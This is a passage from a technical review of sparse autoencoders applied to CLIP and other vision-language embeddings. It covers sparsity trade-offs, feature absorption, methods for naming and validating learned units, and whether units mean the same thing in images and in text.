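The strongest units differ from image to image, so no unit has a permanent place near the front of the ranking. After training, the ranking can be dropped, leaving only ReLU, and the number of active units can then vary by image.

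### Sparsity and reconstruction on CLIP

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of about three million web images, and tested them on ImageNet. Their main measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a guess that always returns the mean embedding. Their "L0" needs care. The term normally means the number of non-zero units, but they use it for the share of units that are zero, so a higher value means a sparser code. With 6,144 units they report:

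| SAE | Share of zeros | Unexplained variance | Dead units in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\lambda$ = 0.03 | 92.0% | 0.185 | 0 |
| ReLU, $\lambda$ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 0.004 | 0 |
| TopK, $k$ = 64 | 95.0% | 0.172 | 335 |
| TopK, $k$ = 256 | 90.0% | 0.011 | 296 |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small $k$ | 82.9% | 0.007 | 4 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.002 | 22 |

The equally weighted Matryoshka SAE is sparser and has lower error than ReLU with $\lambda$ = 0.003. At this size, it also has lower error than TopK with $k$ = 256, but TopK is sparser, so neither is clearly better.

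The TopK figures are also puzzling. With $k$ = 64, at most 64 of 6,144 units can be non-zero, so at least 99.0 per cent should be zero, not the reported 95.0. For $k$ = 256, the share should be at least 95.8 per cent. If the code kept only $k$ units, TopK's advantage in sparsity is larger than the table shows.

Some of these codes are only loosely sparse. One that is 82.9 per cent zeros still has about 1,050 active units, more than the 768 numbers in the original embedding. With 24,576 units, the same Matryoshka design reaches 92.7 per cent zeros and an unexplained variance of 0.003, but about 1,790 units are active, so a person would have more of them to read.

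A user can shorten the list by keeping only the strongest units. When very few units were kept, Matryoshka's reconstructions were slightly worse than those of a TopK SAE trained with $k$ = 32, but they soon became better as more units were kept. The TopK SAE's reconstructions stopped improving soon after the number of units passed 32.

Dead units became a serious problem for TopK in larger dictionaries. With $k$ = 256, TopK had 6,590 dead units out of 24,576, compared with 142 for the Matryoshka SAE that favours small $k$. But Zaigrajew and colleagues trained without any method for reviving dead units, so this comparison leaves out TopK's usual remedy.

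TopK also performed poorly when the input changed. When the team gave caption embeddings to SAEs trained on image embeddings, unexplained variance at 6,144 units rose to 0.366 for TopK with $k$ = 256, but only to 0.060 and 0.026 for the two Matryoshka versions. Lower error didn't make units easier to understand, though, as more of the TopK units than of the Matryoshka units passed the team's strictest checks for a clear name.

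Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, question whether the extra units are needed at all. Their method, CEDAR, learns a rotation $U$ of the embedding space, keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values, and rotates back:

$$\hat z = U^{-1}\,\Pi_k\big(U(z - b)\big) + b$$

where $\Pi_k$ is the step that keeps $k$ coordinates. In a user study with embeddings from CoCa, another vision-language model, participants tended to prefer CEDAR's concepts to those of Zaigrajew and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE. For one photograph of a dog, CEDAR's words included "dog", "husky" and "wolf", and the SAE's included "marley" and "petrol". But a rotation can only offer as many axes as the embedding has dimensions, all at right angles. If CLIP encodes more concepts than that in superposition, some of them have to share an axis.

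### Splitting, absorption and merging

The sparsity term favors describing each embedding with few units, but those units may not match the concepts people would choose. This can cause three failures, all of which are more likely with larger dictionaries.

In **feature splitting**, a general concept splits into narrower ones. A small SAE may have a unit for dogs, while a larger one has units for poodles, huskies and terriers but none for dogs in general. Each unit is easy to interpret, but no single score shows whether a dog is present. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when researchers doubled the size of an SAE's dictionary, only a third of the units in the larger dictionary represented new concepts.

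In **feature absorption**, the unit for a general concept remains but fails to activate on some examples of that concept. Let $g$ be the direction for dogs and $s$ the direction for what sets dalmatians apart, both of length 1 and at right angles. A dalmatian's embedding is $g + s$. Separate units for $g$ and $s$ would reconstruct it with scores that add up to 2. A single unit pointing along $g + s$ gives the same reconstruction with a score of 1.41. Using the single unit therefore lowers both the L1 penalty and the count of active units.

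The encoder can easily produce this gap. If the row for the "dog" unit is $g - s$, the unit's score is 0 for dalmatians and 1 for other dogs. A readout based on this unit misses every dalmatian, and lowering the threshold doesn't help as long as it stays positive. If 4 of the 20 dogs in a test set are dalmatians, recall cannot exceed 0.80.

**Merging**, which the literature calls feature composition, affects independent concepts that occur together. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six units, two of them active for each object, or with nine units for combinations such as "red triangle", only one of them active for each object. If the SAE has room for the three extra units, training for sparsity favours the combinations. Someone looking for red things would then have to find all three "red" units and count activation of any of them as a detection.

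Most direct evidence for these failures comes from language models and artificial data. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues built a toy dataset in which some features appear only alongside a parent feature, as "dalmatian" appears only with "dog". When a child feature was present, the parent's unit stopped activating in a standard SAE but stayed active in their Matryoshka SAE. They saw the same failure in a small language model trained on children's stories. A 300-unit SAE had a unit for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a 1,000-unit SAE, the corresponding unit no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own unit.

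Nested dictionaries help against absorption because an early "dog" unit has to contribute to rebuilding dalmatians before the later "dalmatian" unit is available. If the "dog" unit stayed silent, the error in the early terms of the loss would rise. The version by Zaigrajew and colleagues lacks this protection, because a "dalmatian" unit can be the strongest one for a dalmatian and so take part in every term. Results on absorption for one Matryoshka design therefore don't carry over to the other.

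Measuring absorption requires a concept whose presence is certain. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows a common procedure based on the first letters of words. Researchers find the units that best predict a given letter, then count the words that begin with that letter but do not activate those units. If adding another unit raises F1 by more than 0.03, they record a split. To measure merging, they average each unit's highest cosine similarity with any other unit, reasoning that merged units overlap. Photographs labelled with both species and breed would allow a similar test for images.

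Nested dictionaries reduce all three failures on such tests with the language model Gemma-2-2B, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they don't eliminate the failures. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty for inconsistency across samples and reports less absorption and merging than BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAEs, including on two 8-billion-parameter language models.

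Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAE++* that because nested dictionaries reuse their early units everywhere, a mistake in a general concept can spread to specific ones. They instead keep the first SAE's specific units and train a second SAE on its decoder vectors. The "truck" and "jeep" vectors, for example, can both activate a second-level unit for vehicles, which makes it easier to regroup split concepts. They report more coherent groups of visual concepts in Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA. Their mathematical argument shows how errors could spread through nested dictionaries, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

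### Adding concepts from a chosen list

Even a well-behaved SAE may have no unit for the concept a user cares about. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this with a 65,536-unit SAE, trained on ImageNet embeddings from a late layer of CLIP. They used CLIP-Dissect to give each unit the best-matching name from a list, then counted how many names on the list had at least one unit:

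| Concept list | Names with a unit |
|---|---|
| Broden, a set of visual concepts | 1,153 of 1,197 (96.3%) |
| VLG-CBM, concepts for ImageNet classes | 3,445 of 4,729 (72.8%) |
| DECIDER, concepts for ImageNet classes | 4,333 of 7,827 (55.3%) |
| Common English words | 1,857 of 3,000 (61.9%) |
| Common English words, longer list | 5,596 of 20,000 (28.0%) |

These percentages depend heavily on the length of the list. With Broden there are 55 units for every name, and each unit gets the best available name even if the match is poor. The longest list has about three units per name, and many common words don't describe anything visible. The two ImageNet lists are the most informative, because the SAE was trained on ImageNet and still had no unit for 27 to 45 per cent of their concepts.

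Kulkarni and colleagues also scored each unit for interpretability (how well its activations match its name) and steerability. They measured steerability by setting the unit to a high value while LLaVA was given a blank white image, then comparing LLaVA's one-word description with the unit's name. Only 18.84 per cent of units were above average on both scores. Because the cutoffs are averages, this figure reflects how the two scores combine and doesn't measure how many units are good enough to use.

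Their Concept Bottleneck SAE replaces the worst units with ones for chosen concepts:

1. Train an ordinary SAE and score every unit.
2. Delete the units with the lowest combined scores, keeping 30,000.
3. Add a concept encoder $E$ and a concept decoder $D$, with one unit for each concept on the user's list that the remaining units don't cover.
4. Freeze the old units and train the new ones.

The rebuilt embedding is now a sum of both parts:

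$$\hat z = W'_{dec} f' + b + D\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(E(z - b)\big)$$

where $f'$ and $W'_{dec}$ belong to the old units and at most five of the new ones contribute. Training uses three losses. One restores the reconstruction quality lost in the deletion. Another makes the new units' scores match CLIP's own image-text scores for the concept names. For the last, the rebuilt embedding goes through the concept encoder again, and the resulting scores must match CLIP's too, so that changing a unit changes the embedding in the intended way.

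In LLaVA-1.5, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and average steerability, measured with all other units set to zero, rose from 0.198 to 0.261. Most of that gain comes from deleting bad units, since the old units that were kept already averaged 0.238 for interpretability and 0.263 for steerability. The new units scored 0.323 for interpretability but only 0.231 for steerability. Their interpretability score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because CLIP models supplied both the training targets and the scores.

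Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, supervise the location of a concept as well as its presence. A vision-language model labels whether each concept is in the image, and a segmentation model outlines it. If the label is "absent", the outline becomes empty. For each concept, the encoder predicts a presence score $s_i$ and a mask $m_i$ by minimising

$$\lambda_1 \|S - s\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|M - m\|^2 + \lambda_3 \|W_{merge}\|_1$$

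where $S$ and $M$ are the generated labels and outlines, and the last term limits how many channels or patches each concept draws on. With this encoder frozen, a decoder learns to rebuild the model's features from the masks multiplied by the scores. Finally, 36 unsupervised units learn to rebuild whatever remains. That leaves some room for discovery, but far less than the thousands of units in an ordinary SAE.

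The Concept-SAE team tested localisation on portraits by dividing the reconstruction error in the background by the error on the face. All the concepts were facial, so a higher ratio is better. In three layers of an image classifier, the ratio was 1.40 to 1.47 for Concept-SAE and 0.98 to 1.02 for a method supervised only on whether concepts were present. The improvement is unsurprising because Concept-SAE was trained on outlines. The ratio also measures the face as a single region, so it doesn't show whether the unit for "beard" is localised to the beard.

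### Do learned directions match labelled ones?

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare SAEs with concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict concepts labelled by people and then choose a class from those predictions. Both give a set of concept vectors $D_1, \dots, D_m$ with weights that are never negative. All the vectors that such weights can produce form a cone:

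$$\{\alpha_1 D_1 + \dots + \alpha_m D_m : \alpha_i \ge 0\}$$

If an SAE has captured what people labelled, the labelled directions should lie in or near its cone, and a few units should be enough to rebuild each one. Rocchi and colleagues look for those units with the same kind of sparse, non-negative fit as SpLiCE. They define coverage as the squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. They also measure:

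- alignment, the correlation between units and their closest labelled concepts, both as directions and in their scores across images;
- $R^2$, the share of variation in the labelled concepts' scores that a linear map can predict from all the SAE's units together;
- F1, the agreement between an image's 20 strongest SAE units, each translated into its closest labelled concept, and its 20 strongest labelled concepts.

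An untrained baseline shows how much these measures can be trusted. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, a TopK SAE with random weights had far *higher* coverage than a trained one:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.013 | 0.914 |
| Alignment | 0.343 | 0.134 |
| $R^2$ | 0.763 | 0.204 |
| F1 | 0.172 | 0.047 |

Random directions are spread across the whole space, so their cone covers nearly all of it. With twice as many random directions as dimensions, the cone has a 50% chance of filling the whole space. High coverage is therefore not evidence of learned concepts. A high $R^2$ can also be misleading. On a dataset of bird species, with a different image network, random weights reached an $R^2$ of 0.850, compared with 0.957 for a trained SAE.

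For the vision transformer on the bird data, coverage was about 0.58 with ReLU and JumpReLU, 0.19 with TopK, and 0.75 with random weights. Because random weights scored highest, coverage is a weaker argument for ReLU and JumpReLU than their higher $R^2$ (about 0.90 against 0.80) and higher alignment, though Rocchi and colleagues count it as an advantage. TopK had the better F1, at 0.129 against about 0.10.

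The trained SAEs all have low F1 scores, never above 0.18. Many SAE units combined can largely predict the labelled concepts' scores, but the strongest single units seldom correspond to the strongest labelled concepts. Some mismatch is expected, because an SAE also learns features that nobody labelled. The networks in these tests were trained on images alone, so the numbers may differ for CLIP.

Rocchi and colleagues found the best compromise at an expansion factor of about 2. At higher factors, coverage levelled off while alignment and F1 declined. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that for CLIP, the score of the most monosemantic unit generally rose as the factor increased to 64. The two results are compatible because a larger dictionary can contain a few purer units while its average unit matches human-labelled concepts less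 closely.

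## How does a learned unit get its name, and how is the name checked?

Training gives each SAE unit a position in the dictionary and two vectors, but no name. To name a unit, researchers have to work out what it responds to. Because there are thousands of units, they usually automate this in one of two ways. They find the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to the unit's decoder vector, or they show a multimodal language model images that activate the unit and ask what the images have in common.

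### The nearest word

Automatic naming began with single neurons. An early method, Network Dissection, needed images in which people had labelled the pixels. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced those labels with scores from CLIP. They took a set of unlabelled images, computed the dot product of CLIP's embeddings for every image and every word on a list, and recorded how strongly the neuron responded to the same images. They named the neuron after the word whose scores best matched its responses.

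A plain cosine between the two sets of numbers worked badly, probably because it gave too much weight to images that hardly activated the neuron. Their preferred measure is a softened version of

$$\log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $B_k$ is the set of images that most activate neuron $k$, and $p(t \mid B_k)$ is how well word $t$ fits them according to CLIP. The second term penalises words like "picture" that fit almost any image.

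Each neuron in a classifier's last layer stands for a known class, so the name a method gives it can be checked against the class name. CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name for 58 per cent of 267 such neurons, and Network Dissection did so for 44 per cent. For 500 random neurons, Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5 per cent of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions to be a good match.

An SAE trained on CLIP's image embeddings allows a shortcut, because its decoder vectors lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, skip the images and compare the vectors directly:

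$$\text{name}(i) = \arg\max_{v} \; \cos\big(p_i, T(v)\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the decoder vector of unit $i$, and $T(v)$ is the text embedding of $v$, a word from a list of the 20,000 most common English words. One unit got the name "asleep", and its top images in four datasets showed sleeping animals of various species.

That example came from units with high cosines, which are the easy cases. For a fairer test, Rao and colleagues sampled units with high, intermediate and low cosines and showed people each unit's top images. They rated whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. The images had less in common when the cosine was lower. Some units had consistent images but a name that described them poorly.

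Naming a unit after the word closest to its decoder vector doesn't work everywhere. CLIP's training never compared patch tokens or hidden layers with text, so a decoder vector learned there need not lie near the right word. CLIP-Dissect can still name such a unit because it only needs the unit's activations. Even in the shared image-text space, the result depends on the SAE. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes a classifier for blonde hair that used units from an SAE trained to align images and text. Its most important units had names such as "blonde", "girl" and "woman". An ordinary SAE was much less successful, which the paper attributes to the naming step.

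*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's training and names each unit after the words that activate it most. For most units, the top words matched the top images. But a unit for British things responded to images of currency, buildings and food, while the words that activated it were mostly names of cities, so its top word could describe its images poorly.

### What the word list leaves out

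A unit is named after the nearest word on a list, so the name can only be as good as the list. Rao and colleagues found two units both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added those two phrases to the list, each unit got the right one. When they instead removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively.

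A user who saw only the name "prague" might conclude that the unit recognises a city. Only the list of candidate names had changed, not the unit. A longer list that includes phrases makes this mistake less likely, but it also contains more near-synonyms and more words that match by chance.

### When is a match close enough?

The formula returns a word even for a unit with no clear meaning, so Zaigrajew and colleagues accept a name only if it passes three rules:

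1. The cosine is above 0.42.
2. The best match scores at least 2.0 times as high as the second best.
3. Each unit has only one concept.

They applied the rules to several SAEs, including the 6,144-unit Matryoshka SAE that gives more weight to small $k$. For this SAE, 1,136 matches passed the first rule and 140 passed all three. The 1,136 matches are probably pairings of words and units, because the team's percentages are out of 37,445 items, about six times the number of units. The 140 accepted names cover 2.3 per cent of the SAE's units.

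The cutoff of 0.42 depends on whether the calculation includes the SAE's bias term. Similarities are about 0.5 with the bias and about 0.2 without it, and the lower values would fail the first rule. But more than 95 per cent of concepts had the same best unit either way.

Decoding a single unit shows how a bias can do this. The decoder's output is the unit's vector $p$ plus the bias $b$, and its cosine with a word vector $t$ of length 1 is

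$$\frac{p \cdot t + b \cdot t}{\|p + b\|}$$

Suppose $p$ and $b$ both have length 1 and are at right angles, with $p \cdot t = 0.2$ and $b \cdot t = 0.5$. Without the bias, the cosine is 0.20. Adding $b$ to $p$ raises it to 0.7/1.41, or about 0.50. The score rises because $b$ points partly towards the word, not because the unit matches the word better. For a given word, $b \cdot t$ is the same for every unit, which helps explain why the best unit seldom changes.

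The bias also affects the second rule. If a competing match has $p \cdot t = 0.1$ and everything else is the same, the bias raises its cosine from 0.10 to 0.42. The better match then scores only 1.2 times as high, instead of twice as high. The values 0.42 and 2.0 can therefore be reused only with the whole calculation, including the same CLIP model and word list.

The measured similarity between a unit's assigned name and its true name also depends on the text encoder. When Oikarinen and Weng compared Network Dissection's names with the true class names, the average cosine similarity was 0.69 with CLIP's text encoder but 0.30 with another encoder for the same names.

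A better cutoff would come from running the same naming procedure on random directions and seeing what cosines it produces. If 20,000 word vectors were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest one, so a match of 0.2 would be only slightly better than chance. Real word vectors are far from evenly spread, so the chance level has to be measured.

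### CLIP as its own judge

When CLIP's text encoder is used to name a unit learned from CLIP's image encoder, a high cosine similarity between the name and the unit shows that the two encoders agree, but the name may still be wrong. If CLIP associates arch bridges with Prague, "prague" will score well as a name for the bridge unit. Using CLIP to check whether "prague" fits the unit's top images can't reveal the mistake, just as testing a detector against CLIP's labels can't reveal errors in those labels.

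This is harmless for someone who wants to know which words CLIP associates with a unit, but using the unit to detect bridges requires evidence from outside CLIP. The user study by Rao and colleagues provides some. They also used the human-labelled attributes of a scene dataset as their word list and compared the attributes found by the named units with the labels. Attributes that appeared in both sets made up 18.3 per cent of all attributes in either. Matching images directly with CLIP's text vectors gave 22.0 per cent, so using the units made agreement slightly worse, and neither method agreed closely with the human labels.

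In another experiment, they trained a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs in which landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water. The classifier was 82.8 per cent accurate on test photographs without this pattern. Keeping only the bird-related concepts raised its accuracy to 89.4 per cent, and removing them lowered it to 60.8 per cent. The concepts separated birds from backgrounds well enough to improve the classifier, but this distinction is much coarser than the one between two kinds of bridge.

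### Asking a multimodal model

A multimodal language model can describe a unit in free text, without a word list. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) studied which images to show the model and how to score its descriptions. They used three datasets: computer-generated faces, tissue slides from head and neck cancers, and satellite images.

For each unit, the team showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a group of images that activated the unit and a group that didn't. They prompted it to name the one visual concept present in the first group and missing from the second. To choose the first group, they ranked all activating images by score and sampled at random from those above a chosen percentile. At the 80th percentile, for example, the samples come from the top fifth.

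They compared several sources for the second group:

- random images with low activation;
- the nearest real images, found by shifting an activating image's embedding until the unit's score was low and then retrieving the closest match;
- generated images, made by shifting an embedding in the same way and turning it back into a picture with a diffusion model.

The generated images came in pairs that were meant to differ only in the concept, such as the same face with and without glasses.

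To score a label, Meissen and colleagues adapted a method from language-model research and called it Semantic Label Quality (SLQ). GPT-4.1 gets the label and a set of held-out images, up to 100 that activate the unit and up to 100 that don't. It has to decide for each image whether the labelled concept is present. If $\hat y_j$ is its answer for image $j$ and $y_j$ records whether the unit was active, the score is

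$$\text{SLQ-F1} = F1(\hat y, y)$$

A good label therefore lets someone who can't see the unit's activations predict them.

Random answers get an F1 of about 50 per cent. This F1 appears to be an average of the scores for "present" and "absent", whereas the usual F1 covers "present" alone. One failed label, "Old Wooden Interior Background", had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43. An F1 for "present" alone could not be lower than both its precision and its recall, because it is their harmonic mean. The three numbers would fit a label that GPT-4.1 found in 9 of 100 activating images and in none of the non-activating ones, which would make the label far too narrow.

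The average SLQ-F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Images shown to GPT-4.1 | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating images above the 10th percentile | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Above the best percentile | 65.0 (80th) | 69.9 (40th) | 71.2 (50th) |
| Above the 90th percentile | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Only the most extreme | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| No non-activating images | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
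| Random non-activating images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest real images, by embedding | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated images | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

The first four rows vary the activating images, and the last four vary the non-activating ones. The team estimated that differences below 0.5 to 0.9 points, depending on the dataset, could be due to chance, so the exact best percentile is uncertain, especially for tissue, where the 50th scored 69.5. Using only the most extreme tissue or satellite images lowered the score by well over 0.9 points.

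Generated images helped with faces, where a diffusion model can remove a hat or a pair of glasses without changing anything else, but they made results worse elsewhere. Removing "open water" from a satellite image, for example, means replacing most of the picture, and it isn't clear what should take the water's place. The nearest real images did worse than random ones on all three datasets, probably because few real images differ in only one respect.

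Using 24 images per group instead of one also raised the score, from 48.2 to 60.9 for faces, from 64.3 to 68.1 for tissue and from 63.4 to 69.7 for satellite images.

The main experiments used vision-only encoders (DINOv3 for faces and satellite images, UNI2 for tissue), so most of these results don't concern vision-language embeddings. In a smaller test on faces, using generated images, CLIP scored 67.3, SigLIP 69.2 and SigLIP2 67.0, close to DINOv3's 67.2. This suggests that the method also works on vision-language embeddings, at least for simple synthetic pictures.

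### Why the strongest images can mislead

Many researchers name a unit by looking at the five or ten images that activate it most strongly, but these images can be misleading. In an example from Meissen and colleagues, a unit for hypochromasia, or unusually pale staining of tissue, may activate most strongly on slides with no tissue. Empty slides are pale, but a model naming the unit from them alone would be unlikely to mention staining.

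The images that activate a unit most strongly can also be too similar to show everything it responds to. Suppose a unit responds to 1,000 images of dogs, and the ten strongest all show dalmatians. "Dalmatian" describes those ten but misses most of the other 990. A wider sample would include the poodles and terriers. The faces were an exception, perhaps because the software that generated them produced few odd images.

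Weak activations are harder to interpret. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found this with an SAE for a small language model. People saw five texts, four of which activated a unit, and had to pick the one that didn't. They were right 65 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent when the four came from the strongest activations. Sampling images from the middle of the activation range upwards is a compromise, because the strongest activations alone are unrepresentative and the concept is hard to see in the weakest.

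### Can a wrong label score well?

Meissen and colleagues tested SLQ on concepts whose names they already knew. They trained linear probes for 14 facial attributes and had GPT-4.1 name the probes as if they were unknown units. GPT-4.1's labels scored 85.2 per cent with random non-activating images and 87.5 per cent with generated ones. The true names scored only 88.2 per cent because the probes sometimes responded to the wrong faces.

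GPT-4.1 got some labels wrong, even though the gap between 85.2 and 88.2 is small. It labelled "red lipstick" as "Dark/Black Lipstick" and "dark hair" as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Other labels were nearly right, such as "Wearing a headset with microphone" for "headphones".

The team's own analysis shows why the score can miss such errors. Suppose a unit tracks its true concept with an F1 of $\phi$, and the wrong label overlaps with that concept to a degree $c$, so that a share $c$ of the images with either one also have the other. If precision equals recall and the unit's errors are unrelated to the overlap, the label's score is approximately

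$$\text{SLQ-F1} = c \cdot \phi$$

A score of 0.72 could mean that the label is right and the unit detects its concept with an F1 of 0.72. It could equally mean that the unit detects something else with an F1 of 0.90 and the label fits 80 per cent of the same images. To tell these two cases apart, researchers need images that have one concept without the other, such as grass without a dog.

SLQ avoids using CLIP to judge CLIP, but it is still partly circular because GPT-4.1 wrote most of the labels and judged all of them. If GPT-4.1 mixes up headsets and headphones when writing a label, it may do so again when applying the label, in which case the score won't fall. A different judge, or a sample of human judgements, would help expose such errors.

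### Predicting strength from captions

SLQ only tests whether a unit is active. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) also test how strongly it activates, and where. They divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have LLaVA describe each square. Google's Gemma reads the descriptions from five strongly activating images, together with the unit's scores, and proposes a concept. It then uses the concept to predict the scores for the squares of ten more images, half strongly activating and half random. The Autointerpretability Score is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

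Across 27 combinations of SAE, image encoder and dataset, the averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one setup, shuffling the descriptions between squares reduced the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depended on what the squares showed. A user study compared Gemma's scores with those of 16 participants image by image and found a correlation of 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but it covered only two units and 14 usable images.

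A low score can have several causes. Gemma works from LLaVA's captions, not the image, so it can't name anything the captions leave out, and most of the words in its explanations were rather generic. A larger version of Gemma did no better than the 12-billion-parameter one, which would make sense if the captions were limiting the scores. The scores also didn't correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of SAE quality, including sparsity, reconstruction and how similar a unit's images are, so a sparse SAE with low error may still have units that nobody can name.

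*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reuses the text-based names of units in an existing language SAE instead of labelling new visual units. It feeds image tokens into a frozen language model through a trained projector and looks at which of the SAE's units they activate. This could save a lot of work, as the paper estimates that labelling a new set of units for Gemma-2-2B alone would take about half a million requests to a language model. Names based on text still have to be checked against images, so the paper also measures how often the most strongly activated units match something visible in the image.

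### What a missing name means

If 140 of 6,144 units pass Zaigrajew and colleagues' rules, some of the other 98 per cent may still be meaningful. Some may represent a concept that is missing from the word list or needs a phrase. Others may fail the second rule because they have two almost equally good matches. Some probably do lack a clear meaning, since the low-cosine units in Rao and colleagues' user study had less consistent images.

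Labels from a multimodal model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the unit. For the 512 face units, Meissen and colleagues compared labels made using random non-activating images with labels made using generated ones. Both labels scored above 75 per cent for 116 units, and neither did for 281. For 114 units only one label did, so a researcher who had tried only the other method would have wrongly rejected the unit. Choosing the better label for each unit raised the average score to 72.1 per cent, although part of that gain comes from choosing and scoring the labels on the same test.

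Paulo and Belrose argue that a unit can be interpretable even if nobody can put its meaning into a short phrase. In their test, people pick the one text out of five that doesn't belong, so the unit needs no label. A third of the 56 units scored over 80 per cent, where guessing would give 20, and only one in seven scored below 30. The same test would work with images, and it could separate units that have a pattern but no good name from units that have no pattern.

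The model may encode smiles even if no SAE unit is named "smile". The SAE may have split the concept into separate units for grins and laughs, or spread it over many units with other names. A linear probe trained on labelled faces could still detect smiles in the same embeddings.

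## Does a unit mean the same thing in images and in text?

When researchers name a unit after the nearest word in CLIP's text space and then use it on photographs, they assume that it stands for the same concept in text and images. If the unit responds to captions about dogs but not to pictures of dogs, its name is right for text, but it can't detect dogs in images. Naming a unit from the images that activate it most avoids this risk if the unit is used only on images.

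### How one concept gets two units

Suppose every image embedding contains a direction $i$ and every text embedding contains a direction $t$, and let $g$ and $c$ be the directions for dogs and cats. All four have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The embedding of a dog photograph is then $i + g$ and that of its caption is $t + g$, while the embedding of a cat photograph is $i + c$ and that of its caption is $t + c$. The difference between $i$ and $t$ is the modality gap.

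An SAE with one unit for each of the four directions would rebuild every embedding exactly, with two active units each time. An SAE with separate units for dogs in images ($i + g$), dogs in text ($t + g$), cats in images and cats in text would also rebuild every embedding exactly, but with only one active unit. If the decoder vectors have length 1, the activations add up to 2 with the shared dog unit and to 1.41 with the separate ones. Both an L1 penalty and a limit on active units therefore favour separate units. These units merge an animal with a modality, just as "red triangle" units merge a shape with a colour.

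Naming by the nearest word makes matters worse. The word "dog" has the embedding $t + g$, scaled to length 1:

| Unit | Cosine with "dog" | Active on dog photographs | Active on dog captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs in text | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| Dogs, shared | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Dogs in images | 0.50 | Yes | No |

The unit with the perfect match never responds to a photograph.

Real SAEs may learn units shared between images and text because sharing takes up less of the dictionary. For 100 concepts, separate units would fill 200 places, while shared ones would need only 102. Subtracting each modality's mean before training would also encourage sharing by removing $i$ and $t$, although some modality differences would remain because they vary from input to input in real data.

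### Counting the units that serve one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for this split in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and Apple's AIMv2. They ran COCO's images and captions through the models and trained BatchTopK SAEs on the resulting 600,000 embeddings, with both modalities together. Each unit then got a modality score:

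$$\frac{\bar f_{img}}{\bar f_{img} + \bar f_{txt}}$$

where $\bar f_{img}$ and $\bar f_{txt}$ are its average activations on images and on text. A score of 1 means that the unit responds only to images, and 0 means only to text.

In all four models, most units scored near 0 or 1, with fewer around 0.5. The paper shows this in histograms but gives no count, so the result can't be stated more precisely than "most units". Weighting each unit by its average activation put almost all the weight on single-modality units. The SAE learned more image units when the training mix had more images, and more text units when it had more captions.

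A unit used for one modality can still have a direction that barely distinguishes images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each concept vector as a classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. Many vectors did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, though those of the most active units were often nearly perfect.

The team attributes the apparent contradiction to the SAE's sparsity step. Suppose a "dog" unit gets an encoder value of 0.50 on dog photographs and 0.45 on dog captions, and only values above 0.48 survive. The unit is then active on the photographs but not the captions, so it seems to respond only to images even though the two values are close. The plain dot product with the concept vector might still find dogs in captions, but that would have to be tested. A direction that doesn't separate images from text may still mean different things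 in each.

Single-modality units can also work in pairs. For an image unit $j$ and a text unit $k$, the bridge score is

$$B_{jk} = \overline{f_j^{img} f_k^{txt}} \times (p_j \cdot p_k)$$

The first factor is the average product of the two units' activations over matching images and captions, and the second is the cosine between their decoder vectors. In the example above, suppose half the image-caption pairs are of dogs and half are of cats. "Dogs in images" and "dogs in text" both have an activation of 1.41 on every dog pair, so their average product over all pairs is 1. Their cosine is 0.5, so their bridge score is 0.5. "Dogs in images" and "cats in text" are never active on the same pair, so they score 0. All the bridge scores add up to 1, which is exactly the average dot product between a rebuilt image and its caption, so images and captions can match even when they share no units.

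In the real models, an image unit for surfboards had strong bridges to a cluster of related caption units. But a bridge shows that two units are associated, and associated units may not mean the same thing. An image unit for kitchens and a text unit for refrigerators could have a high score because kitchens and refrigerators often appear together.

### The Iso-Energy assumption and the aligned SAE

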